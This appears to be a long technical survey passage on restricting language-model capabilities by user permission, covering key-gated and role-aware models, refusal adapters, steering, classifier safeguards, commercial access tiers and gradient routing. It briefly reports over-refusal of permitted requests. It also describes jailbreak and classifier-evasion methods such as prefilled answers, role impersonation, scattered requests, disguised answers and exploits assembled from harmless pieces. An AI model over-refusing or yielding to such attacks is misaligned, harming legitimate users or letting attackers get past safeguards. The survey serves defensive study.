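Saha and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, on medical and legal questions. They used these in place of dangerous questions because OpenAI's terms prohibited training on those. On new questions from the same sources as the training data, both models refused the unauthorised user 100% of the time. On medical examination questions from other sources, GPT-4o still refused 100%, but GPT-4.1-mini refused only 63.8%. GPT-4o also wrongly refused about 15% of the authorised user's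 legal questions from one outside collection.

The researchers then tried one class of jailbreak, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. They used the questions from the training sources, on which neither model had made an error. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o at most 0.6% of the time, compared with 6.6% to 21.0% when the model had only written instructions about whom to refuse. It succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini 23.3% to 44.2% of the time, depending on how many words the attacker supplied.

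With SudoLM, GPT-4.1-mini refused every unauthorised question in the ordinary test but answered more than four in ten under a simple attack. A refusal rate near 100% without a key therefore doesn't show how well a model would resist a jailbreak.

The result for GPT-4o is the best evidence that a learned gate can benefit from this kind of signal. When the researchers repeated one version of the attack with the authorised style, its success rate rose from 0.4% to 93.3%, so the hidden signal was controlling the outcome. The model only has to recognise which style a question is in, which is easier than judging whether the question is harmful. But the researchers tested only one fairly simple attack and did not search for wording that would blur the two styles. The preprint of May 2025 claims resistance to prompt-based jailbreaks in general, while the abstract that Saha and colleagues published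 that November claims it only for jailbreaks that supply an opening.

### Job titles in place of passwords

Many organisations would rather grant access by role than hand out keys. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained models to apply an organisation's rules based on the user's position, such as "CEO", which software adds to the prompt before each question. They invented organisations with 20 roles, in which a manager inherits the permissions of the people below.

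The models should have denied access for half of the 1,000 questions in each test set. In 300 of those 500, someone inside the organisation asked for material reserved for a different role. In another 100, the role did not exist in the organisation, and in the last 100, the role's label was garbled. The researchers tested language models that only decide whether to allow access, language models that write either the whole answer or a refusal, and smaller classifiers.

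Without any jailbreak, on questions adapted from an existing collection, language models that decided whether to grant access wrongly granted it in 20% to 31% of the forbidden cases. Language models that wrote full answers did so in 24% to 34%, and the smaller classifiers in 18.3% to 58.1%. These figures are averages across mismatched, invented and garbled roles.

The task is part of the trouble, because Almheiri and colleagues derived the permissions for the adapted questions by grouping similar questions automatically, and the boundary between two roles may not have followed any rule a person could state. But the small classifiers did no better on questions written for particular roles, with error rates between 28% and 77%. A model that learns permissions from examples has to infer the policy for cases the examples don't cover, whereas ordinary software can look up exact permissions in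 a table.

A job title isn't secret either. The software writes the user's real title into the prompt, but the user's own text follows it in the same sequence of tokens and can contain a different title. SudoLM at least uses a random string, which an attacker can't guess.

### A gate that reads one token

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) keeps the key in the prompt but greatly reduces what the gate can read. Its system, LOCKET, is unrelated to the other Locket, so "the key-token adapter router" is a clearer name.

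The router is meant to stop a model fine-tuned on a company's emails or legal files from repeating people's names and addresses to anyone who asks. Shaaban and Elmahallawy leave the original model unchanged and train two detachable adapters for it, one on the raw documents and the other on copies in which software has masked the personal details. A correct key attaches the first adapter, and anything else attaches the second.

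The key is a string of 20 letters and digits that the company adds as one token to a private copy of the vocabulary. It must come first in the prompt, right after the marker that opens every text. In the first pass, the model processes the prompt with no adapter attached, and a small trained network reads the internal state at the key's position and picks an adapter. In the second, software removes the key, attaches the chosen adapter and generates the answer.

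Text after the key cannot change the choice, because the model's internal state at each position depends only on the tokens at that position and before it. At the key's position, those tokens are the opening marker and the key. An anonymous user can write thousands of words claiming to be an administrator without changing the numbers that reach the gate. This is true regardless of how well the training went.

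The gate is learned in the sense that a network trained on about 19,000 examples computes it from the input. Training could therefore have produced a gate that some ordinary word at the start of a prompt would open. Because the gate's input is so small, the researchers could test every possibility. They placed each of the 128,259 tokens in Llama-3.2-1B's vocabulary at the start of a prompt, and only the key selected the revealing adapter. The gate assigned every other token to the safe adapter with a probability of at least 0.993. Nobody could run the same check on SudoLM, because its gate takes in the whole prompt and even 10 tokens allow 10⁵¹ combinations.

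Shaaban and Elmahallawy also ran 3,922 prompts, including jailbreaks, altered keys and genuine keys in the wrong place, and the router chose correctly every time. The jailbreak results confirm that the software behaves as designed, but they add little else because the design already rules out any effect from later text. The sweep through the vocabulary is more informative, though it covers only one model with one key. The training set also included the tokens that had come closest to opening the gate during development, which suggests that a new gate should be checked before use. The researchers treat the sweep as a check before each release.

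The altered keys failed because the ordinary software that splits the prompt into tokens produces the key token only if all 20 characters match. This means the password is checked before the network runs. A short program could then look up the key and attach the right adapter, so it is hard to see what the trained gate adds. The design resists jailbreaks largely to the extent that it behaves like an external gate.

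It also differs from SudoLM in where it stores the restricted knowledge. When the safe adapter is attached, the model doesn't use the weights trained on the raw documents, so a jailbreak prompt can't bring them back. In one test with 15,000 generated texts, an attacker recovered 46 genuine personal details with the correct key and 3 with a wrong one.

The key can still leak, and anyone who has it gets the revealing adapter until the company replaces the key, which requires retraining the small gate but neither adapter. Someone who stole the adapter files could attach the revealing adapter without a key. Shaaban and Elmahallawy leave for later study whether an attacker could recover the key from the model's behaviour, or defeat the router by adaptive search or over several turns of conversation.

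## Does it help if the service, not the prompt, says who the user is?

If a service takes the user's permissions from an account record, the prompt contains no key to guess or copy. People can still share a login, but the provider can close that account without retraining the model.

Researchers have built several systems that get the user's permissions from the server but leave the restricted knowledge in the running model. Some add extra weights trained to refuse, while others steer the model's internal state towards what the user is allowed to access.

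### Locket's refusal adapters

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a system for selling a chatbot's features separately. A provider might charge extra for mathematics or database queries and want one model to serve customers who had bought different combinations. The researchers suggest that the system could also lock dangerous features, but they did not test this.

The provider leaves the original model unchanged and trains one adapter for each feature. Each adapter makes the model refuse to provide its feature. When a customer logs in, software finds the features the customer lacks access to, combines the adapters for those features and attaches the result to the model. In the virology example, the anonymous user's session would run with a virology-refusal adapter and the laboratory's would run without it. Attaching an adapter takes about a second per session and does not slow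 the answers afterwards.

Here, giving a user permission removes a restriction from the model rather than adding an ability. If the software fails to attach an adapter, the user gets the restricted feature, and if nobody has trained an adapter for a subject, every user has access to it. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, users would have no access unless they were given permission.

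He and colleagues train each adapter with a loss that has two parts:

*L* = *L*(utility) + *L*(robust)

The utility part penalises the adapter for changing the model's predictions on ordinary conversations. The robust part uses a question *x* about the locked feature, its correct answer *r*, and a fixed refusal *c* stating that the user is not authorised. Before each update, software searches for a change δ to the model's internal activations that makes the correct answer more likely and the refusal less likely. A cap limits the size of δ. With δ in place, training then adjusts the adapter to reduce

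−ln π(*c* | *x*, δ) − ln[1 − π(*r* | *x*, δ)]

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a text. Suppose that without δ, the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the correct answer 0.05. The loss is only 0.16, so ordinary refusal training has little left to correct. If the search finds a δ that changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.5, the loss is 2.30 and training has a clear weakness to work on. Once the adapter has raised the refusal to 0.9 and lowered the answer to 0.01 under the same δ, the loss is down to 0.12. Real answers are long and have far smaller probabilities, but the calculation is the same.

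A jailbreak also works by changing the model's internal activations, so training against the worst changes the search can find may protect against prompts that nobody has written yet. Training on ordinary refusal examples often fails to do this. Protection isn't guaranteed, because a prompt might produce a change that is larger than the cap or that the search missed.

### Combining refusals without refusing everything

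A customer who lacks three features needs three adapters at once. Each adapter adds a matrix to the weights in some of the model's layers. The obvious way to combine adapters is to add their matrices, but this can make the model refuse too much, because every adapter makes refusal more likely. He et al. found that the model then answered every prompt with a string of apologies.

Their solution is to limit the strength of the combined matrix. They measure strength by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input. The limit for each layer is

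limit = τ × (the largest norm of any single adapter in that layer)

where τ is a setting between 0 and 1. If the combined matrix is stronger than the limit, the software multiplies it by the limit divided by its norm.

The rule shrinks the sum of the adapters most when they reinforce each other. Suppose the provider has a mathematics adapter with a norm of 2.0 and a database adapter with a norm of 1.5, and sets τ to 0.85. The limit is 1.7. If both adapters push in the same direction, their sum has a norm of 3.5, and the software multiplies it by 1.7/3.5, or about 0.49. If they act on entirely separate directions, the sum has a norm of 2.0, and the software multiplies it by 0.85.

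If τ is too high, the model refuses permitted questions, and if it is too low, the locked features start working again. The researchers chose τ separately for each combination of locked features, using 100 examples from each test set, and the chosen values ranged from 0.45 to 0.9. Using test questions to choose τ may make the results look slightly better than they should. Tuning each combination separately also takes more work as features are added, since four features can be locked in 15 combinations and eight in 255.

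He and colleagues tested the method on two 7B models and one 8B model. They locked mathematics, SQL queries, conversation summaries, and a broad test of general knowledge. Every locked feature scored zero in every combination. On one model, they also tried eight existing ways of combining adapters. Seven made the model refuse nearly everything, and the eighth left the locked features with average scores of 29% to 48%.

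Locket works less well when features overlap. The general-knowledge exam includes mathematics questions, and locking it together with SQL reduced Llama-3-8B's mathematics score from 28% to 21%. This is the largest loss that He and colleagues report, and they describe it as 7%, but those 7 percentage points are a quarter of the model's original score. In another test, they locked as many as eight features, including law, history and psychology. With six locked, the model still scored 12% on history, which was locked. With seven locked, its score on philosophy, which was still permitted, fell from 49% to 34%. Virology similarly overlaps with immunology and general biology, so a virology lock could worsen permitted answers while still letting some restricted ones through.

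### Password locks and Locket under attack

For comparison, the researchers trained password-locked models that refuse when the password is missing. They attacked both kinds of lock with four classes of jailbreak, using 1,000 questions for each feature.

| Class of attack | Success against password locks | Success against Locket |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts filled with worked examples | 12–92% | 0–2% |
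| Automatic search guided by the model's gradients | 25–87% | 1–3% |
| A second model that writes and refines prompts | 55–94% | 2–3% |
| A system that collects and reuses attack strategies | 68–97% | 3–5% |

The improvement is large, but the location of the credential probably doesn't explain it. These attacks targeted refusals, which both systems had learned through training. None involved stealing a password or impersonating a paying customer. Locket's adversarial training more likely explains the difference, and a developer could train a password-locked model the same way. Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit breaking also makes password locks more robust, as He and colleagues agree. But when He and colleagues used it to lock mathematics and SQL together, the model still scored 38% on mathematics, compared with 40% without any lock.

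The success rates are also approximate. He and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal words such as "sorry" or "unable". This measure wrongly counts nonsense as a success and an answer that apologises and then solves the problem as a failure. Checking whether the attacker got a correct answer would have been more informative.

The 5% may be a best case. The researchers attacked models with only one feature locked, and they describe the result as an upper bound on robustness. A customer who lacks several features gets a combined adapter that the software has scaled down, which could be easier to overcome. The researchers gave the attacker a copy of the locked model, but the attacks had fixed budgets, such as 125 rounds of the gradient-guided search, and were not designed specifically to defeat Locket's adversarial training. They expect an arms race in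 which stronger attacks may get past Locket and developers retrain the adapters in response. They also locked features in a 70B model, but report no attacks on it.

Locket's features were ordinary skills, for which a 5% success rate for attacks may be low enough. Few people would go to that trouble for one mathematics answer in 20. Restricted virology is different, because an attacker who asks 200 questions and succeeds on 5% of them gets 10 answers, even before retrying the failures.

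### Moving the model's internal state

Zhang and colleagues enforce permissions without training new weights. Their example is a company whose five departments should get different answers to the same question. The researchers first run sample questions for each department through the model and record its internal state at the last token. They then average the states for each department to get that department's anchor. They do this at a few middle layers, where the departments are easiest to tell apart.

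The response to a question depends on how far the model's state is from the anchor for the employee's department, which the server supplies. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the system refuses. In between, the software adds a correction to the state *h*:

*v* = α(*c*ₚ − *h*) − β Σ(*c*ⱼ − *h*)

Here *c*ₚ is the anchor for the employee's own department, and the sum covers the anchors *c*ⱼ for departments the employee may not access. The first term pulls the state towards permitted answers, and the second pushes it away from forbidden ones. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02.

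Real states contain thousands of numbers, but a single number is enough to show the effect. Suppose the current state is 7, the permitted anchor is 2 and the only forbidden anchor is 10. The correction is 0.6 × (2 − 7) − 0.02 × (10 − 7), or −3.06, which moves the state to 3.94. Almost all of the movement, 3 out of 3.06, comes from the pull towards the permitted anchor.

The main attack was role impersonation, in which an employee falsely claims another role in the prompt. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it succeeded 89% to 92% of the time when the model had no access rules, 28% to 31% when the system prompt contained the rules, and 8% to 10% with Zhang and colleagues' method. The false claim could not change the department recorded by the server, but it still sometimes led the model to give a forbidden answer.

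It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from steering. In ordinary use, the rate of forbidden terms in the answers was 1.3% both at the chosen steering strength, α, and with α set to zero. The outright refusals may therefore account for much of the protection against attackers, but the researchers did not measure the two effects separately. Their tests used synthetic company data and single questions, and they reported no adaptive attack that searches for wording to bring the state close to the permitted anchor. They acknowledge that an attacker could gather information over several turns, which their method does not track.

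### Permit and information already in the prompt

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to information that the system has put in the prompt. For example, a hospital's model might read a patient's full record when the person asking is allowed to see only the symptoms, not the name or address. *PERMIT* compares the model's internal state under different permission instructions and finds that most of the differences lie in a few directions. In Llama3.1-8B, 17 of 4,096 directions account for 80% of the variation.

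Permit learns a set of 32 directions that all permissions share, and a small transformation for each permission. The server chooses the transformation, and the software applies it at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + αRᵀ(*z̃* − *z*), where *z* = R*h* and *z̃* = W*z* + *b*

R extracts the permission-related part of the state, W and *b* change that part according to the user's permission, and Rᵀ puts the change back. Suppose the state has two numbers, 4 and 3, and R extracts only the first. If W and *b* would change the 4 to 1 and α is 0.5, the software moves the first number halfway, to 2.5, and leaves the second at 3. Sun and colleagues train R, W and *b* on examples of permitted answers while leaving the original model unchanged.

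In ordinary use, Llama3.1-8B leaked forbidden information in 97% of its answers without access rules, 9% with rules in the prompt and none with Permit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 97%, 42.2% and 2.5%. Sun and colleagues also tested Llama with jailbreaks (which they call prompt injections) that told it to ignore its rules or claimed administrator privileges. The leakage rate was 14% with rules in the prompt and 1% with Permit.

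These attacks were weak, since they raised leakage only from 9% to 14% even when written rules were the sole protection. Permit's 1% leakage is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker. The measure also counted only exact matches with forbidden fields, so it could miss an age of 35 revealed as "mid-thirties". Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and expect that stronger adaptive attacks may succeed. They recommend Permit as an addition to existing access controls.

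If a record has clearly labelled fields, ordinary software could delete the forbidden ones before the model reads it. A prompt can't make the model reveal an address that it never received and can't infer. Sun and colleagues argue that such filters can miss information that the model infers or assembles from permitted text. Their method may help protect that information.

### Why a learned router is not an access gate

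A mixture-of-experts model already chooses which parts of itself to use, so it might seem to offer a ready-made gate. Many current open models have this design, including GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and Qwen3.5. In the version that Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) describe in *SEAL*, some experts process every token and a router chooses among the others. A layer's output is

*h*(*x*) = Σ *g*(*x*) + Σ *r*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

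where *x* is the token's internal state, *g* stands for the shared experts and *f* for the routed ones. The value *r*(*x*) is 1 for each expert that the router picks and 0 for the rest. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 routed experts in each layer and uses 8 for each token. A provider might hope to keep virology in a few of them and rely on the router to withhold those from the anonymous user.

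The router can't use the service's information about who the user is, because its only input is *x*, which the model computes from the prompt. If the laboratory and the anonymous user send identical text, the router picks the same experts for both. The provider could add a sentence about the user's status to the prompt, but an anonymous user could imitate that credential too.

Researchers have shown that prompts can influence the router's choice in ways that weaken a model's refusals. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that ordinary safety training only partly fixes this. When they trained all of a small model's weights to refuse jailbreaks, some of the improvement came from routing harmful requests to experts that already refused, and the experts that had produced harmful answers were not fully corrected. When they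 forced the trained model to use its original routing, its share of safe responses fell from 99–100% to 54–61%.

Their own method starts with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one in plain wording that the model refuses and one as a jailbreak that works. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Software finds the experts that are more active for the jailbreaks. If an expert is active for 30% of jailbreaks and 10% of plain requests, the difference is 0.2. Training teaches the experts with the largest differences to refuse, while the router stays fixed.
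2. Training adjusts the router so that a jailbreak activates roughly the same experts as the plain request, while the experts stay fixed.

A model trained this way still gave safe responses 94% to 96% of the time when the original routing was restored. Liang and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that used full access to the weights to search for wording that would obtain a harmful answer and avoid the retrained experts. It succeeded 85% of the time against the original model, 60% after ordinary safety training and 12% after their training. They ran this attack on only one small model. A version of the method built for conversations gave safe responses only 45% to 55% of the time against an automated attacker that could adapt over several turns.

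How well the training worked also depended heavily on which jailbreaks it included. When the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B against one class of jailbreak, its share of safe responses to the other two ranged from 0% to 50%. Training on all three raised that share to 100% for each class, but the model then wrongly refused 24% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, up from 5%.

Meng and colleagues avoid relying on the router by training refusal into the shared experts, which run no matter which other experts the router selects. They report that this reduced attack success by up to 60%, and that combining it with a defence for the router lowered the attack success rate to 4.8%.

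Both methods teach the model to refuse harmful requests from everybody, so it would refuse the laboratory as well as the anonymous user. To treat them differently, the provider needs a control that uses the account record, such as the mask that Huang and Singh apply before the router chooses experts. They also tested a version without the mask, in which the router could choose freely between public and private experts. It handled 58.7% of 75 tool-use problems correctly, compared with 50.7% for the public model and 72.0% when the software allowed only private experts. Without the mask, authorised users benefited less from the private experts, and nothing in the design prevented other users from reaching them.

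A server-side credential prevents the anonymous user from impersonating the laboratory to the server. But Locket and steering only make the restricted answer less likely, and the model still contains it. If the assumptions of Wolf and colleagues' theorem hold, some prompt can still elicit the answer, and an attacker who finds that prompt doesn't need the laboratory's account.

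## How do commercial services restrict capabilities today?

Commercial services also determine a user's permissions from their account, but they mostly use those permissions to choose which filters to place around a model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops GPT, both vet certain users and then relax some restrictions for them.

### One model in two versions

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 runs with classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories, which block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards. Anthropic had already split one model this way in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general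 use* (2026).

A virology laboratory could apply for looser biology safeguards through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic plans to offer Mythos 5.1 through a similar programme for cybersecurity. The technology site tbreak reported that only a set of US organisations had access at launch. Enterprise customers can also benefit from the restricted skills indirectly, through a product powered by Mythos 5.1 that scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches.

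The classifiers have to go by the activity, since they can't detect the user's purpose. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which are often all an attacker has. Anthropic acknowledges that this blocks some innocent work.

On most interfaces, when the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's tests of cyber skill, the classifiers fired so consistently that Anthropic rates Fable 5.1's performance in this area as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. The tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. Switching models this way resembles giving the anonymous user a separate model, except that it depends on a classifier flagging the request. If a prompt gets past the classifiers, Fable 5.1 answers with the same knowledge as the model the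 vetted user gets.

The model's own refusals provide some backup to the classifiers. Without the classifiers or a system prompt, it gave harmless answers to 94.67% of single harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. Anthropic also found that it is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it cannot verify. If the classifiers miss a request, an anonymous user might therefore get the model to comply by falsely claiming to work at a certified laboratory.

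### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved cybersecurity users. OpenAI measured how often each version completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits:

| Access | What the user gets | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol with system-level filters | 1.5% |
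| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to the most sensitive requests because GPT-5.6 Sol had learned to refuse them, so OpenAI had to change the weights to make the model comply. Removing the filters did make a large difference to less sensitive work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90% for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real.

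The extra training also aimed to improve the model's skills, and it did so on one test of exploit development. But on ExploitBench, a harder test, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue did best at the standard length. Much of the restricted skill was therefore already in the model that ordinary customers use.

OpenAI also protects the credential by checking identities and, since 1 September 2026, requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. Individual members who do not turn on the stronger account security get ordinary access, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

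GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI is limiting advanced cyber work at first to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to tell Fortune (2026) which organisations.

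OpenAI does not say whether these testers use the same weights as the public. Its results for Astra with Daybreak Blue resemble those for GPT-5.6 Sol. Completion of proof-of-concept exploits rose from 2.4% to 92%, but Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests. Removing filters without changing the weights would produce this pattern, but other designs could too. The results also don't show what the first testers received.

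One of Astra's restrictions is built into its weights. OpenAI trained the model to have a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky. Astra then refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would otherwise answer. As in sudoLLM, the service decides how to treat the user, and the model has learned to act on that decision. OpenAI does not explain how the setting reaches the model. If it arrives as text in the prompt, the user's own text might be able to counteract it.

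### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the system from which Anthropic's classifiers descend. It was trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules describing harmful and permissible content. One classifier read the user's prompt and another read the answer as the model produced it. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computation, which limited its use.

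*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that could get past this arrangement. One scatters a harmful request through harmless material, and the other disguises the answer to look harmless to a classifier that has not seen the question. Both tend to make the model less capable. Two attacks that combined these methods reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

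The researchers therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This cost 50% more than the earlier pair, so they added a cheap first check. The final system works in three steps:

1. As the model writes, a probe multiplies the numbers in its internal state by learned values and adds up the results. It averages this score over recent tokens so that a single odd token does not stop the answer.
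2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model trained as a classifier reads the exchange. This happened for about 5.5% of real traffic.
3. Software combines the two scores and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

The combined score is

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

Suppose the limit is zero and the probe gives a suspicious score of 2. If the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65 and the software blocks the answer. If the classifier gives −3, which indicates more confidence that the exchange is harmless, the combined score is −0.25 and the answer continues. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

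The probe adds almost no computation because it reads internal state that the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. A fast classifier flags content about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model trained to reason about safety rules checks the flagged content. For some higher-risk uses, classifiers that read Astra's internal state can also pause an answer partway through while another check determines whether it is harmful.

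All of these classifiers are trained networks, so they share the main weakness of a learned gate.

### What the red-teaming found

Cunningham and colleagues asked red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to find a single method for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one method got answers to at least six of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

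| Classifier system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The costs are relative to the other classifier systems, so 3.5 does not mean 3.5% of the cost of running the main model. The first row is a newer version of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate is below the original 0.38%.

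Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They took 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability, and none found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. This is strong evidence that breaking the system takes a lot of work, but weaker evidence that it is more robust than earlier versions. If vulnerabilities turned up at the same rate per attempt as in the third system, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the first system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The questions and the rewards for testers also changed between rounds.

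A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that more determined attackers would find. Its testers found no way to make the third system answer all eight questions either. But experts outside the programme, using substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for that system, which work on most or all of the restricted requests in a subject.

In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system would have refused about one request in 2,000. Most customers don't ask about pathogens, so the refusal rate for a virology laboratory could be much higher. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many real attacks succeeded, because an attack that the classifiers missed would not be counted as a refusal.

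### What outside evaluators found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, found vulnerabilities in every system it examined. But for some kinds of malicious request, the effort experts needed for a jailbreak differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

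The institute later found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-5.6 Sol. The method took six hours to develop, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

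The developers' accounts of jailbreak testing for Fable 5.1 and Astra rely on their own teams and private organisations, and include no results from the institute. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working exploit from the model alone.

In ten sessions, however, Trajectory Labs got useful pieces of an attack by asking for things that Anthropic permits. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic argues that the weaker model could probably have done about as well without that help. Even so, the sessions show that screening each conversation separately can miss an attacker who assembles an answer from harmless pieces.

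OpenAI reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though it told them which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class processors, far beyond the means of most attackers.

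OpenAI also attacked Astra without its production filters. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking its earlier models. To partly guard against Astra having been trained on similar prompts, OpenAI took half of them from an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data.

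The hours in these tests can't be used to rank the services. It took six hours to develop a successful attack on GPT-5.5, while testers spent a total of 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal one. The testers also had different goals, from answering questions about weapons to producing working exploits, and different information about why their attempts failed. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards report private because some details could help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Astra's resistance comes from its weights and how much from its filters.

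SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's biology safeguards with ordinary requests rather than jailbreaks. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The answers that got through in the GPT-5.6 Sol test varied in how dangerous they were.

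## Can restricted knowledge be stored in a part of the model that is switched off?

A classifier or a learned refusal leaves virology knowledge in the model that answers anonymous users. A developer could instead store that knowledge in separate weights during training and switch them off for anyone without permission. Ordinary training makes this difficult because every text can change every weight, so the developer has to control which weights learn from which texts.

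### Gradient routing

During training, software first runs a passage through the network to get its predictions, then works backwards from the errors to find the gradient for each weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the first step alone and change the second. They multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the passage. In the simplest case, the mask *a* is 1 for the parts of the network that should learn from the passage and 0 for the others, and each weight changes by

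−η × *a* × (gradient for that weight)

where η is a small number that sets the step size. If η is 0.1 and the gradient is 2, the weight falls by 0.2 where the mask is 1 and stays the same where it is 0. The whole network still helps to predict the passage, but only part of it learns from it.

The first test of this idea used images of handwritten digits. A network compressed each image into 32 numbers and rebuilt the image from them. Images of the digits 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the last 16. A second network that received only the last 16 numbers could rebuild the digits 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

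Cloud and colleagues then trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "antibodies", and directed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. A neuron is a unit that combines the numbers it receives into one new number. After training, they deleted those neurons, which is a form of ablation (switching off or deleting part of a network).

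The researchers measured the effect using the model's loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A higher loss means worse predictions. Ablation damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on general text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then tried to restore its biology knowledge by training on two hazardous examples. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology texts, compared with 0.03 on general text. The gap on the biology texts was still 0.17 when the 20 chosen tokens were excluded, so the deleted neurons had held more than a short list of words.

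### Modules with switches

Roland and colleagues turned this idea into gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a much smaller block, called a module, for each restricted domain. In a model with 800 million parameters, the core had 6,400 neurons in each of 24 layers and each module had 640. The output of the blocks in a layer is

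*h*(out) = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*)

Here *h* is the internal state that enters the blocks, *E*₁ is the core and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is a switch set to 0 or 1, and *m*₁ is always 1. Suppose that, for one number in the state, the core produces 5, the virology module produces 2 and the cybersecurity module produces −1. The virology laboratory, which has no access to cybersecurity, gets 5 + 2 = 7. The anonymous user gets only the core's 5.

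During training, the label on each passage sets GRAM's switches, because GRAM has no learned router to set them. When the model is in use, the provider's software can set the switches from the user's account record, which makes them an external gate.

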